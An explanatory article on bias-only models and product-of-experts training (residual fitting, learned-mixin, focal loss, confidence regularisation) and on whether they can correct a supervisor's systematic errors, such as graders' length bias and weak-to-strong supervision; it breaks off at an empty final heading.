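# Bias-only models and product-of-experts training against a supervisor's systematic errors

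## Supervisors with systematic errors, and students that copy them

A supervised machine-learning model learns from examples labeled with answers by a supervisor, which can be a person or another model. When the supervisor makes mistakes, the model can learn them along with the task. One proposed remedy is to build a separate, deliberately limited model of the mistakes (a bias-only model), let it account for them while the main model trains, and then discard it. Researchers developed this remedy for language datasets whose labels were mostly correct but easy to guess. Whether it also works against a flawed supervisor depends on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes and how much anyone knows about them beforehand.

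### A grader who favours long answers

Essay graders are a familiar example of the problem. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) analysed 2,389 English essays by upper-secondary students in Germany and Switzerland. Trained raters had marked the essays by the standards of the TOEFL, a widely used test of English as a foreign language. The students' proficiency in English, together with background factors such as gender and cognitive ability, explained 38% of the variation in the marks. Adding word count explained another 24%. Part of that may be fair, since an argument needs some room to develop and the proficiency measures left out grammar and vocabulary. But 24% is a lot for word count to explain, and Fleckenstein and colleagues lean towards calling at least some of it bias. They also note that developers usually model essay-scoring software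 on human ratings, so the software takes on the raters' bias.

Collecting more marks does not help here, though it would help with ordinary sloppiness. Suppose an essay deserves 60 points out of 100, and each grader's mark scatters around that by about 10 points because of mood or fatigue. The average of 100 independent graders then scatters by only 10/√100 = 1 point. Now suppose every grader also adds 5 points because the essay is long. The average of 100 graders lands near 65, and the average of 10,000 graders lands even closer to 65. In symbols, grader *i* gives essay *x* the mark

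$$m_i(x) = q(x) + b(x) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where *q* is the true quality, *ε* is random error and *b* is systematic error, meaning a mistake that one can predict from the essay. Averaging shrinks *ε* and leaves *b* where it was.

A model in training rarely gets many labels for the same essay, but it can combine the labels of similar essays. If a grader flips "pass" and "fail" at random on 20% of all essays, 80% of the good essays are still labeled "pass", and a model that learns the more common label gets them right. If the grader instead passes weak essays whenever they run over 400 words, "pass" is the more common label among long weak essays, and training on more of them only makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

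Chatbots learn from graders with systematic errors. Developers train them partly on people's choices between two answers to the same question, and Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) argue in *BA-DPO* that biases the annotators share "do not average out" in such data. In MultiPref, a public collection with 227 annotators, they looked at pairs in which one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The longer answer won about 73% of the time. That figure overstates the bias by some unknown amount, because a longer answer is sometimes the better one. The amount can't be determined from the votes alone. Ferrara and colleagues prove that annotators who all overrate an attribute to the same degree produce the same votes as annotators for whom the attribute really is worth that much.

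Length bias varies in size and direction between supervisors. Fleckenstein and colleagues asked 84 trainee teachers to mark a selection of the same essays, and the trainees tended to give shorter texts higher marks, mainly among the weak ones. The experiment used trained raters' marks as the standard of quality, so the same pattern could appear if those raters overrated length. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese preference data, reports that human annotators leaned towards the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and towards the shorter one when it was very large. AI models that grade other models' answers also vary. On pairs where the longer answer contained padding, *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a length preference of +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, where zero means no preference. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length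 bias in 21 AI judges, but it tested them on one benchmark with one grading instruction and warns against generalising from the result. Modelling a length bias therefore requires measuring it in the particular supervisor being used.

### Log-odds and cross-entropy

A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. With two labels, the odds of a label with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. A probability of 0.73 has odds of about 2.7 to 1 and log-odds of about 0.99, the figure Ferrara and colleagues give for long answers in MultiPref. A probability of 0.27 has log-odds of about −0.99.

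Log-odds are convenient because separate influences on a judgement add up. In the model that Ferrara and colleagues use, the log-odds that an annotator prefers one answer equal the difference in quality plus a fixed bonus if only that answer has the favoured attribute. If that attribute is length, a bonus of 0.99 raises the chance that the annotator prefers the longer of two equally good answers from 50% to 73%. The same bonus makes the choice even when the annotator would otherwise prefer the shorter answer 73% of the time.

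Cross-entropy measures how badly a model's probabilities fit the labels, and most training procedures for classifiers work by reducing it. For a single definite label it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to that label: 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. If the supervisor supplies probabilities *q* in place of a definite label, the cross-entropy is

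$$-\sum_c q_c \ln p_c ,$$

with the sum running over the classes *c*, and it is smallest when the model's probabilities match the supervisor's exactly.

A systematic error puts that minimum in the wrong place. For example, the shorter answer might always be better in some group of pairs, while the supervisor picks the longer one 73% of the time. On these pairs, a model that gives the longer answer a probability of 0.73 has an average cross-entropy of 0.58. A model that gives it 0.27, and so favours the better answer, has 1.04. Training on the supervisor's labels therefore pushes towards the first model, which is wrong about every pair in the group.

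### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to study flawed supervision without hiring flawed humans. The team, at OpenAI, was worried about future models whose work people cannot fully check, such as a program of a million complicated lines. As a stand-in for that situation they let a small language model supervise a large one:

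1. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels, which means that they train it a little further on the task in question. This is the weak supervisor. Its predictions on a fresh set of examples are the weak labels.
2. They fine-tune a larger pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels, to see how well it could have done. Its score is the ceiling.

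The performance gap recovered, or PGR, places the student between the other two:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of a test right, the student gets 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A student at 80% would have a PGR of 1, a student at 60% would have a PGR of 0, and a student that does worse than its supervisor would have a negative PGR. If the ceiling were only 62%, an error of one percentage point in measuring the student's score would change the PGR by 0.5. A PGR of 0 doesn't prove that the student copied its supervisor, because a student scores 0 whether it copies the supervisor perfectly or makes the same number of mistakes on different questions.

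In these 2023 experiments with models from the GPT-4 family, the students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On a set of 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. At predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth. Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to what the large model already learned in pretraining, so the weak labels only have to indicate the right task. In a Bayesian account by researchers at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's own rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student's prior favours the truth. On that account, enough data should reduce the student's advantage, and Burns and colleagues expect that plain training on unlimited weak labels would end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. How much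 students copy with realistic amounts of data has to be measured.

PGR is still the usual measure. In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a PGR of 0.23 for two human researchers who spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and 0.97 for a team of Claude agents that continued the work. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain did not carry over to production, so a PGR near 1 on one dataset and one pair of models is fairly limited evidence about other settings.

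### Natural language inference and its shortcuts

The idea of modelling an error in order to remove it developed largely on another task, natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example whose premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The premise entails that at least three people are on the dock. It contradicts the hypothesis that she is not taking money for any of the sticks, and it is neutral on whether she sells them to help provide for her family.

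For the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, paid workers read a premise and wrote one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory hypothesis. They often put "not" in contradictions, added a purpose to neutral sentences, and wrote entailments by replacing specific words with more general ones, such as "dogs" with "animals". Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right, while always choosing the most common label would get 34 or 35%. More sophisticated models seemed to rely on the same clues. The best of the three that they retested scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, but 72.7% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong.

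*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that this shortcut also appears in datasets written by language models instead of paid workers. It is avoidable, though. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a newer dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two models that saw only the hypothesis scored between 21 and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

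Word overlap is another shortcut, which a model can take only if it reads both sentences. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words but does not entail it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the examples in MultiNLI's training data where all the words of the hypothesis came from the premise. Of these, 2,158 were labelled entailment and 261 were not. About half of the 261 had a negation in the premise only, so a model could handle them by learning a second shortcut. They then built HANS, a test set in which half of the examples have this overlap without entailment. Four models of the time, including BERT, did well on MultiNLI's own test but mostly scored under 10% on that half of HANS, where guessing would give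 50%.

### Two meanings of bias

Researchers use the word "bias" both for these datasets and for the essay grader, although the faults are different.

The labels in the inference datasets are right. Gururangan and colleagues write that the clues "do not render any particular example incorrect"; the problem is which examples the workers happened to write. A model that properly compared the two sentences would fit the training labels well, but a model that looks for "not" also fits many of them, and training does little to favor the proper comparison. The two models differ on an out-of-distribution test such as HANS, where the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

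The grader's labels are systematically wrong. A model that judged essays perfectly would disagree with the grader about every long, weak essay the grader passed, so it would fit the training labels worse than a model that shared the grader's preference for long essays. A remedy for biased datasets has to steer the model between solutions that all fit the labels, but a remedy for a biased supervisor has to get the model to contradict the labels that are wrong.

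A shortcut learned from correctly labelled data can lead a supervisor to give its student wrong labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study this in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, where a weak supervisor learns from correct labels on an unbalanced sample. In their example, most cows are photographed in pastures and most camels in deserts, so a supervisor that relies on the background may call a cow on sand a camel. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the student always outperforms the supervisor, given enough weak labels, if unusual cases such as cows on sand are equally common in the supervisor's training data and the student's. If the proportions differ, the student may not improve on the supervisor even with unlimited weak labels.

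The hope is that the remedy for datasets will also work for supervisors. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train a bias-only model whose only input is the shortcut. They then train the main model together with it, in the simplest version by multiplying the two models' probabilities (a product of experts), and use the main model alone afterwards. Because the bias-only model already accounts for what the shortcut explains, learning the shortcut in the main model does less to reduce the training loss. For the essay grader, a model of the grader's preference for length would replace the model that looks for "not".

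Clark and colleagues state that the method needs prior knowledge of the bias. For inference data, that knowledge is easy to get, because one can hide the premise or count shared words. For the grader, one can count words, though it is unclear how much of the length effect is fair. For a small language model that gets four questions in ten wrong, nobody has a list of what misleads it. Burns and colleagues describe their own setting as a "particularly difficult debiasing problem where the bias is unknown". The errors come from the weak model's lack of ability and depend on the input, which makes them much harder to deal with than labels that flip at random. Researchers do have the weak supervisor itself and can run it on any input, but its answers mix the errors with everything it gets right.

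## How a product of experts keeps a modelled bias out of the main model

Clark and colleagues base their training loss on the product of experts, which they take from a 2002 paper by Geoffrey Hinton. Two other groups arrived at the same loss at about the same time: He, Zha and Wang in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019), and Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019).

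### The training procedure

1. Choose inputs that carry the shortcut but are insufficient for the task, such as the hypothesis without its premise.
2. Train the bias-only model to predict the labels from those inputs, with ordinary cross-entropy.
3. Freeze it, so that its parameters no longer change.
4. Run both models on each training example, multiply their probabilities class by class, and rescale the results to sum to one.
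5. Compute the cross-entropy of the product against the label.
6. Update the main model's parameters to reduce that loss.
7. After training, discard the bias-only model and test the main model alone.

If the main model gives class *c* the probability *p* and the bias-only model gives it *b*, the product gives it

$$\hat p_c = \frac{p_c\, b_c}{\sum_k p_k\, b_k}.$$

Suppose a hypothesis contains "not", and the bias-only model gives contradiction, neutral and entailment the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The main model, which has read both sentences, gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each class gives 0.16, 0.05 and 0.03, which rescale to 0.67, 0.21 and 0.13. A bias-only model that gives every class 1/3 would leave the main model's probabilities unchanged.

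Most of the prior knowledge goes into the first step, training the bias-only model. For the word-overlap shortcut, Clark and colleagues gave a linear classifier five features, including whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise and what share of them do. They also forced it to give neutral and contradiction equal probabilities, because this shortcut only separates entailment from the rest. Any kind of predictor can serve as the bias-only model, but one that is too accurate causes trouble. He and colleagues tried three, one of which sums the word vectors of each sentence and ignores word order. It classified 81% of the SNLI test set correctly. They point out that a bag of words still carries some of a sentence's meaning, so not all of that accuracy comes from shortcuts. Training with the product weakens the main model's incentive to learn anything the bias-only model predicts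 well, including what it predicts from meaning.

### The derivation from Bayes' rule

Clark and colleagues justify the multiplication by splitting the input *x* into two parts. One part, *x*ᵇ, holds the features that the bias-only model uses, and the other, *x*⁻ᵇ, holds everything else. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(c \mid x) &= p(c \mid x^{-b}, x^{b}) \\
&\propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^{b} \mid c, x^{-b}) \\
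&= p(c \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^{b} \mid c) \\
&\propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\; \frac{p(c \mid x^{b})}{p(c)} .
\end{aligned}
$$

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every class", and the rescaling removes such factors. The second line applies Bayes' rule with *x*⁻ᵇ held fixed. The third line requires the two parts to be independent given the label. Among contradictions, for example, the presence of "not" must carry no information about the rest of the sentence pair. The fourth line applies Bayes' rule again.

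The main model should learn the factor *p*(*c* | *x*⁻ᵇ), the probability of each label given everything except the bias. Training on this factor directly is usually impossible, because the biased features are part of the sentence, and deleting "not" changes what the sentence means. Clark and colleagues therefore train the product to match *p*(*c* | *x*) and let the bias-only model supply its own factor, hoping that the main model learns the other. The main model still sees the whole input, including the word "not", but it should not learn to use the word as a shortcut, because doing so no longer improves the product's predictions.

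Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, state the result more exactly. The main model that minimises the product's loss satisfies

$$p^{*}_c \propto \frac{P(c \mid x)}{b_c},$$

where *P* is the true frequency of the labels in the training data. So the best main model is the full prediction with the bias-only prediction divided out. If *b* really equals *p*(*c* | *x*ᵇ) and the independence assumption holds, only the intended factor remains, apart from the class prior *p*(*c*).

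Clark and colleagues drop the prior in practice. This makes no difference in MultiNLI, where the three labels are about equally common, and in a task that involved answering questions about pictures, they wanted the main model to lose its preference for common answers anyway. Dropping the prior would matter for a grader who passes 80% of all essays. If everything except length gives an essay a 0.7 chance of a pass, a main model trained without the prior learns values proportional to 0.7/0.8 for "pass" and 0.3/0.2 for "fail", so it gives "pass" only 0.37 and fails the essay. Multiplying its probabilities by the class frequencies afterwards and rescaling them to sum to 1 would restore the 0.7.

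### The gradient on one example

A classifier computes a score *z* for each class and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them, an operation known as the softmax. Training changes the scores a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. With *y* as the correct class, the product's loss is

$$L = -\ln \hat p_y = -z_y - \ln b_y + \ln \sum_k b_k e^{z_k},$$

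and differentiating it gives the push on the score of class *k*:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \mathbb{1}[k = y] - \hat p_k .$$

The first term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the correct class gets an upward push equal to 1 minus the probability the product assigns it. Ordinary training uses the same formula with the main model's own probability *p* in place of the product's.

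An untrained main model gives three classes 1/3 each, so the product at that point equals the bias-only model's output.

| Bias-only model's probabilities (correct class first) | Push on the correct class | Push on the second class | Push on the third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias-only model | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | +0.95 | −0.90 | −0.05 |

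Training on an example that the shortcut already solves hardly changes the main model. An example on which the shortcut misleads changes it more than in ordinary training, and nearly all of the downward push on the class scores falls on the class that the shortcut favours.

Adding up the effects of a group of examples shows what happens to the shortcut. Take 100 training pairs whose hypothesis contains "not", of which 90 are contradictions, 5 are neutral and 5 are entailments. In ordinary training, the 90 contradictions push the score for contradiction up by 0.67 each and the other 10 push it down by 0.33 each, a net push of about 57 towards associating "not" with contradiction. With a bias-only model that gives contradiction 0.90, the 90 push the score up by 0.10 each and the 10 push it down by 0.90 each, so the two totals are both 9 and cancel. The main model therefore learns nothing from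 the word "not" alone, but it can still learn from anything else that separates the 90 from the 10.

This cancellation requires the bias-only model to be calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives a probability of 0.90 are right 90% of the time. If it gives contradiction 0.97 in the same group, the upward pushes add up to 2.7 and the downward ones to 9.7, so the main model learns to lower the probability of contradiction whenever "not" appears. By the formula for the best main model, that probability ends up at about 0.12, well below the neutral 0.33. Xiong and colleagues prove for two classes that, once the calibration error passes a threshold, further error makes the main model agree less often with the unbiased answer. They also found that the usual bias-only models for MultiNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER were poorly calibrated. They therefore add a calibration step between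 training that model and using it. The simpler version, temperature scaling, divides the bias-only model's scores by a single fitted number.

Even a calibrated bias-only model can lower the main model's accuracy on ordinary data. With two classes, Xiong and colleagues show that the main model switches away from the best in-distribution answer exactly when the bias-only model gives that answer a higher probability than it has given the full input. Suppose the probability of contradiction given the full input is 0.8. If the bias-only model gives contradiction 0.75, the main model still predicts it, with probability 0.57. If the bias-only model gives it 0.9, the main model's probability falls to 0.31 and it predicts the other label. An overconfident bias-only model makes such switches more common.

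Later in training, the push toward the correct class depends on both models. When the main model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, ordinary training pushes by 0.40. The product pushes by only 0.04 if the bias-only model gives the correct class 0.90, and by 0.86 if it gives that class 0.05 and a wrong one 0.90. In the second case, the main model must give the correct class about 0.99 for the product to reach 0.9. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues describe the two extremes. If the bias-only model is certain and right, the gradient vanishes and the example has no effect on training. If the bias-only model is uniform, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training.

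### Learned-mixin and the entropy penalty

The independence assumption fails when the rest of the input shows how reliable the shortcut is. Suppose one group of workers used "not" regardless of the label, and the main model can recognise their style. On their pairs the bias-only model still gives contradiction 0.90. If nothing else in a pair points to a label, the product fits best when it gives each class 1/3, so the main model has to cancel out the bias-only model by giving contradiction 0.03 and the other two classes 0.49 each. This is harmless while the two models are combined, but the main model is later used alone, and it will then avoid contradiction without any evidence against it. Clark and colleagues saw a milder form of this overcompensation in an experiment with a planted cue.

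Their learned-mixin lets the strength of the bias-only model vary from one input to the next:

$$\hat p_c \propto p_c\, b_c^{\,g(x)}, \qquad g(x) = \ln\!\left(1 + e^{v \cdot h(x)}\right).$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the main model's last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its class scores, and *v* is a vector it learns along with its other parameters. The formula for *g* keeps it positive, so the main model can't reverse the bias-only model's ranking of the classes. At *g* = 1 the result is the plain product, and at *g* = 0 the bias-only model has no effect. If the bias-only model gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the 0.90 counts as 0.68 at *g* = 0.5 and as 0.99 at *g* = 2.

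In an example from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures, the learned weight *g* tended to be higher when the bias-only model's expected accuracy was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.77 over the test data. The bias-only model saw only the type of question, which corresponds to its first few words, and it preferred the answer "no" for questions starting with "Is this a". The weight was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?" and 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", which can't be answered with "no".

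Because the main model can choose *g*, it can also absorb the shortcut into its own probabilities and set *g* to zero, which reduces the loss to plain cross-entropy. The product's loss does not penalize this. For the 100 pairs with "not", a uniform main model with *g* = 1 fits the labels perfectly, and so does a main model that gives contradiction 0.90 with *g* = 0. Clark and colleagues found the second kind of solution in practice. On a reading-comprehension task, with a bias-only model that picks the sentence sharing the most distinctive words with the question, *g* averaged 0.13, and the method brought no improvement.

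They therefore add a penalty to the loss:

$$R = \lambda\, H\!\left(\text{softmax}(g(x) \ln b)\right), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_c q_c \ln q_c .$$

*H* is the entropy, which is largest when the probabilities are evenly spread. For bias-only probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, *H* is 1.10 at *g* = 0, 0.39 at *g* = 1 and 0.04 at *g* = 2. The penalty is now largest at *g* = 0, where the bias-only model is ignored. On the reading-comprehension task, the penalty raised the average *g* from 0.13 to 5.16.

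The entropy keeps falling as *g* grows, though, so the penalty favours 2 over 1 as well as 1 over 0. At *g* = 2, the main model that best fits the pairs with "not" gives contradiction a probability of only 0.03. Xiong and colleagues exclude learned-mixin from their result about the best main model because its trainable weight breaks the link between *b* and what the main model learns. The outcome of training depends heavily on the penalty's strength λ. Clark and colleagues used values from 0.005 to 2.0 on different tasks and chose them using test-set scores, which they acknowledge as an important caveat. Avoiding this requires other examples on which the shortcut fails and the right answer is known. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, had no such examples for their comparison, so they kept the default strength.

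### Residual fitting

He, Zha and Wang arrive at the product differently, by fitting a residual, much as a statistician might predict essay marks from word count and then study what is left over. They first train a biased classifier with scores *s* and freeze it. They then train a second classifier with scores *d* so that the sum *s* + *d* predicts the label. The second classifier therefore has to supply what the first leaves unexplained. At test time they use *d* alone.

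Adding scores is the same as multiplying probabilities. Each model's probability for a class is the exponential of its score divided by a total that is the same for all classes, and the totals cancel:

$$\frac{e^{s_c + d_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k + d_k}} = \frac{e^{s_c} e^{d_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k} e^{d_k}} = \frac{b_c\, p_c}{\sum_k b_k\, p_k} .$$

Residual fitting with cross-entropy and the plain product of experts are therefore the same method, with the same gradient. For the 100 pairs with "not", the biased classifier already matches the label frequencies, so the residual is zero for every class, which corresponds to a probability of 1/3 for each.

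The residual view does make one thing easier to see. Taking the logarithm of the product for the correct class gives

$$\ln \hat p_y = \ln p_y + \ln b_y - \ln \sum_k b_k\, p_k .$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second doesn't depend on the main model. The third works as a regulariser, steering the main model towards solutions that overlap little with the bias-only model. If the bias-only probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, a main model that copies them has an overlap of 0.815, and one with uniform probabilities has 0.333.

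Models trained this way converged slowly, so He et al. gave BERT 8 passes through the data instead of 4, and gave two older models 80 instead of 30. Convergence was probably slow because the gradients are small on the many examples that the biased classifier gets right.

### Reweighting and the debiased focal loss

A simpler approach leaves the main model's probabilities alone and changes how much each example counts. Clark and colleagues use this as a baseline, weighting each example by 1 − *b*, where *b* is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. An example with *b* = 0.90 counts a tenth as much as usual, and one with *b* = 0.05 counts almost fully. He and colleagues tried a cruder version that deletes every example the biased classifier gets right. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng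 and colleagues, 2020) divides each batch's weighted loss by the sum of its weights, so a batch full of easy examples has as much influence as any other.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues generalise the weight to the debiased focal loss:

$$L = -(1 - b_y)^{\gamma} \ln p_y .$$

Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy and setting it to 1 gives Clark and colleagues' reweighting. The default is 2, which cuts an example at 0.90 to a hundredth of its normal influence. (Their paper prints the formula without the minus sign; *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), which re-implements the method, includes it.)

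Weights scale all of an example's pushes by the same factor, so they never single out the class that the shortcut favours. They also depend only on the bias-only model, so once that model is fixed, they stay the same throughout the main model's training. With enough training on a group of examples that look alike to it, a main model gives each class a probability proportional to the label's frequency times its weight. For the 100 pairs with "not", reweighting leads to a probability of 0.49 for contradiction, so part of the shortcut survives. The focal loss with γ = 2 leads to 0.09, which overcorrects, although the focal loss scored higher than the product on HANS. The shortcut cancels exactly under the focal loss when there are only two classes, the bias-only model is calibrated and γ = 1.

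Examples can also be weighted by 1/*b*. Xiong and colleagues include this weight in their analysis because it has the same best main model as the product, for any number of classes. But the weights can get very large. An example with *b* = 0.05 counts 20 times as much as usual, and one with *b* = 0.01 counts 100 times as much, so a few odd examples can dominate a batch.

In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) uses the name "product of experts" for a weighting scheme that does not multiply probabilities. An example's weight falls as the bias-only model's confidence in its most probable label rises, whether or not that label is correct. An example on which the bias-only model is confidently wrong therefore loses as much weight as one on which it is equally confident and right, although an actual product of experts treats the first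 kind of example as the most informative.

### Training both models at once

Clark and colleagues train the models in two stages, and *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses the same order, with the weaker model frozen before the main model starts training. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train both models together. The bias-only model can then be a small branch that shares a sentence encoder with the main model. The bias-only loss updates the branch but must not reach the shared encoder, since it would otherwise train part of the main model to represent the shortcut. The loss on the product updates the main model.

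Joint training, presented as a matter of convenience, also changes what happens early on. A bias-only model that has learned nothing gives close to uniform predictions, so multiplying by them has almost no effect. The main model therefore trains in the ordinary way at first and may start to pick up the shortcut. The cancelling pushes begin only once the bias-only model has learned the shortcut too, which may happen quickly for a simple model with few features.

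With several known shortcuts, one can multiply in several bias-only models:

$$\hat p_c \propto p_c\, b^{(1)}_c\, b^{(2)}_c \cdots b^{(K)}_c .$$

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues multiply together bias-only models for the hypothesis-only and word-overlap shortcuts, and Liu and colleagues add a third for sentence length. For the focal loss, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues average the bias-only outputs instead. Multiplying several bias-only models requires the assumption that the shortcuts are also independent of one another given the label. If two of the models pick up the same cue, it counts twice, which has the same effect as *g* = 2 in learned-mixin. Two models that each give contradiction a probability of 0.90 for "not" would drive the main model's probability of contradiction down to 0.03.

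*Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a later variant that freezes the bias models and adds the plain cross-entropy, multiplied by 0.3, to the product's loss. An untrained main model then gets a push of 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.30 on an example where the bias-only model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90. However, the pushes from the pairs with "not" no longer cancel, so the main model again learns a little of the shortcut.

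### Confidence regularisation

Adding back some cross-entropy makes sense if the examples that the shortcut solves are worth learning from. *Guide the Learner* (2023) raises the same concern, that the product can undermine helpful, unbiased examples. A pair may contain "not" and also be a genuine contradiction, from which a model could learn how the two sentences conflict. The bias-only model's output doesn't distinguish it from a pair in which the word is the only useful clue. Clark and colleagues concede that their method effectively reduces the amount of training data. They would prefer a method that makes the main model solve these examples without the shortcut, but suspect that this would require control over how the model reaches its answers.

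Utama and colleagues found that these same examples accounted for most of the accuracy that a product-trained model lost on MultiNLI. Multiplying the bias-only model back in at test time recovered the lost accuracy, but the poor performance on HANS also returned.

Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every example in training and makes the main model less sure about the easy ones. It uses a third model:

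1. Train a teacher, with the same architecture as the main model, on the labels in the ordinary way.
2. Train a bias-only model, and for each example record β, the probability that it gives to the correct label.
3. Raise the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β and rescale them.
4. Train the main model from scratch to match the result.

In symbols, with *t* for the teacher's probabilities, the target for class *c* is

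$$q_c = \frac{t_c^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k t_k^{\,1-\beta}} .$$

At β = 0 the target is the teacher's own output, and as β approaches 1 the target approaches a uniform distribution. If the teacher gives the correct class 0.90 and the others 0.05 each, and β is 0.90, the targets are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so the correct class is still highest, but only narrowly. The method has no strength setting to tune. It needs a teacher that has already been trained, so *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* describes it as hard to train in one go.

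The next table shows the push on the correct class under each method. In the first two columns of numbers, the bias-only model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 and the others 0.05 each. In the last column, it gives the correct class 0.05 and one wrong class 0.90. The teacher gives the correct class 0.90 in every column.

| Method | Bias-only model right, main model at 0.33 | Bias-only model right, main model at 0.90 | Bias-only model wrong, main model at 0.33 |
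|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | +0.67 | +0.10 | +0.67 |
| Product of experts, residual fitting | +0.10 | +0.006 | +0.95 |
| Reweighting (γ = 1) | +0.07 | +0.01 | +0.63 |
| Debiased focal loss (γ = 2) | +0.007 | +0.001 | +0.60 |
| Confidence regularisation | +0.07 | −0.50 | +0.55 |

Early in training, confidence regularisation behaves much like reweighting. The methods differ once the main model has become confident. On an easy example, the product and both weighting schemes still push the main model's probability for the label up, though very weakly, so the example does not correct a main model that has learned the shortcut elsewhere. Confidence regularisation pulls that probability back towards 0.40.

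That works as long as the dataset contains plenty of examples that the shortcut doesn't solve. In MultiNLI, a bias-only model built on word overlap gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 12% of the training examples. In a dataset of question pairs from Quora, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, the figure was 53%. Utama and colleagues found that most of the targets for the Quora data were close to uniform, which may have left the main model too little to learn from. Its accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs fell.

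## What changes when the labels themselves are wrong

A main model trained with a product of experts learns the frequencies of the training labels divided by the bias-only model's probabilities. When a weak supervisor writes the labels, this division gives the truth only if the bias-only model captures exactly the supervisor's error. The definition of that error depends on how truth and error combine in a label. Researchers describe this combination in two ways, which lead to different training losses.

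### Truth plus error in log-odds

For the essay grader, the additive model is

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid x)}{P(\text{fail} \mid x)} = t(x) + e(x).$$

Here *t*(*x*) is the log-odds of a pass that a fair grader would give essay *x*, and *e*(*x*) is what the actual grader adds because of the essay's length. Multiplying two models' probabilities adds their log-odds, so a product of experts fits the actual grader's log-odds as *t*(*x*) + *e*(*x*), with the main model supplying *t* and the bias-only model supplying *e*.

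Suppose a fair grader would pass a certain kind of long, weak essay with probability 0.31, a log-odds of −0.8, and the actual grader adds 1.5 to the log-odds for length. The actual grader's log-odds are then 0.7, so 67% of these essays pass. Ordinary training would teach the student to pass them with probability 0.67. If a bias-only model supplies the 1.5, the main model fits the labels best at −0.8, so it fails these essays even though most of them are labeled "pass". A product of experts can therefore contradict wrong labels, given the right *e*.

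A bias-only model trained in the usual way, to predict the marks from word count, doesn't learn the right *e*. It learns everything that length predicts, including the credit that long essays deserve for better-developed arguments. If that deserved credit is worth 0.5, the bias-only model learns an effect of about 2.0. A long essay with *t* = 0.3, which a fair grader would narrowly pass, then gets −0.2 from the main model, or a 45% chance of a pass. Multiplying the bias-only model back in at test time can undo this kind of loss when the labels are correct, but with a biased grader it would also bring back the undeserved 1.5.

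### The error channel

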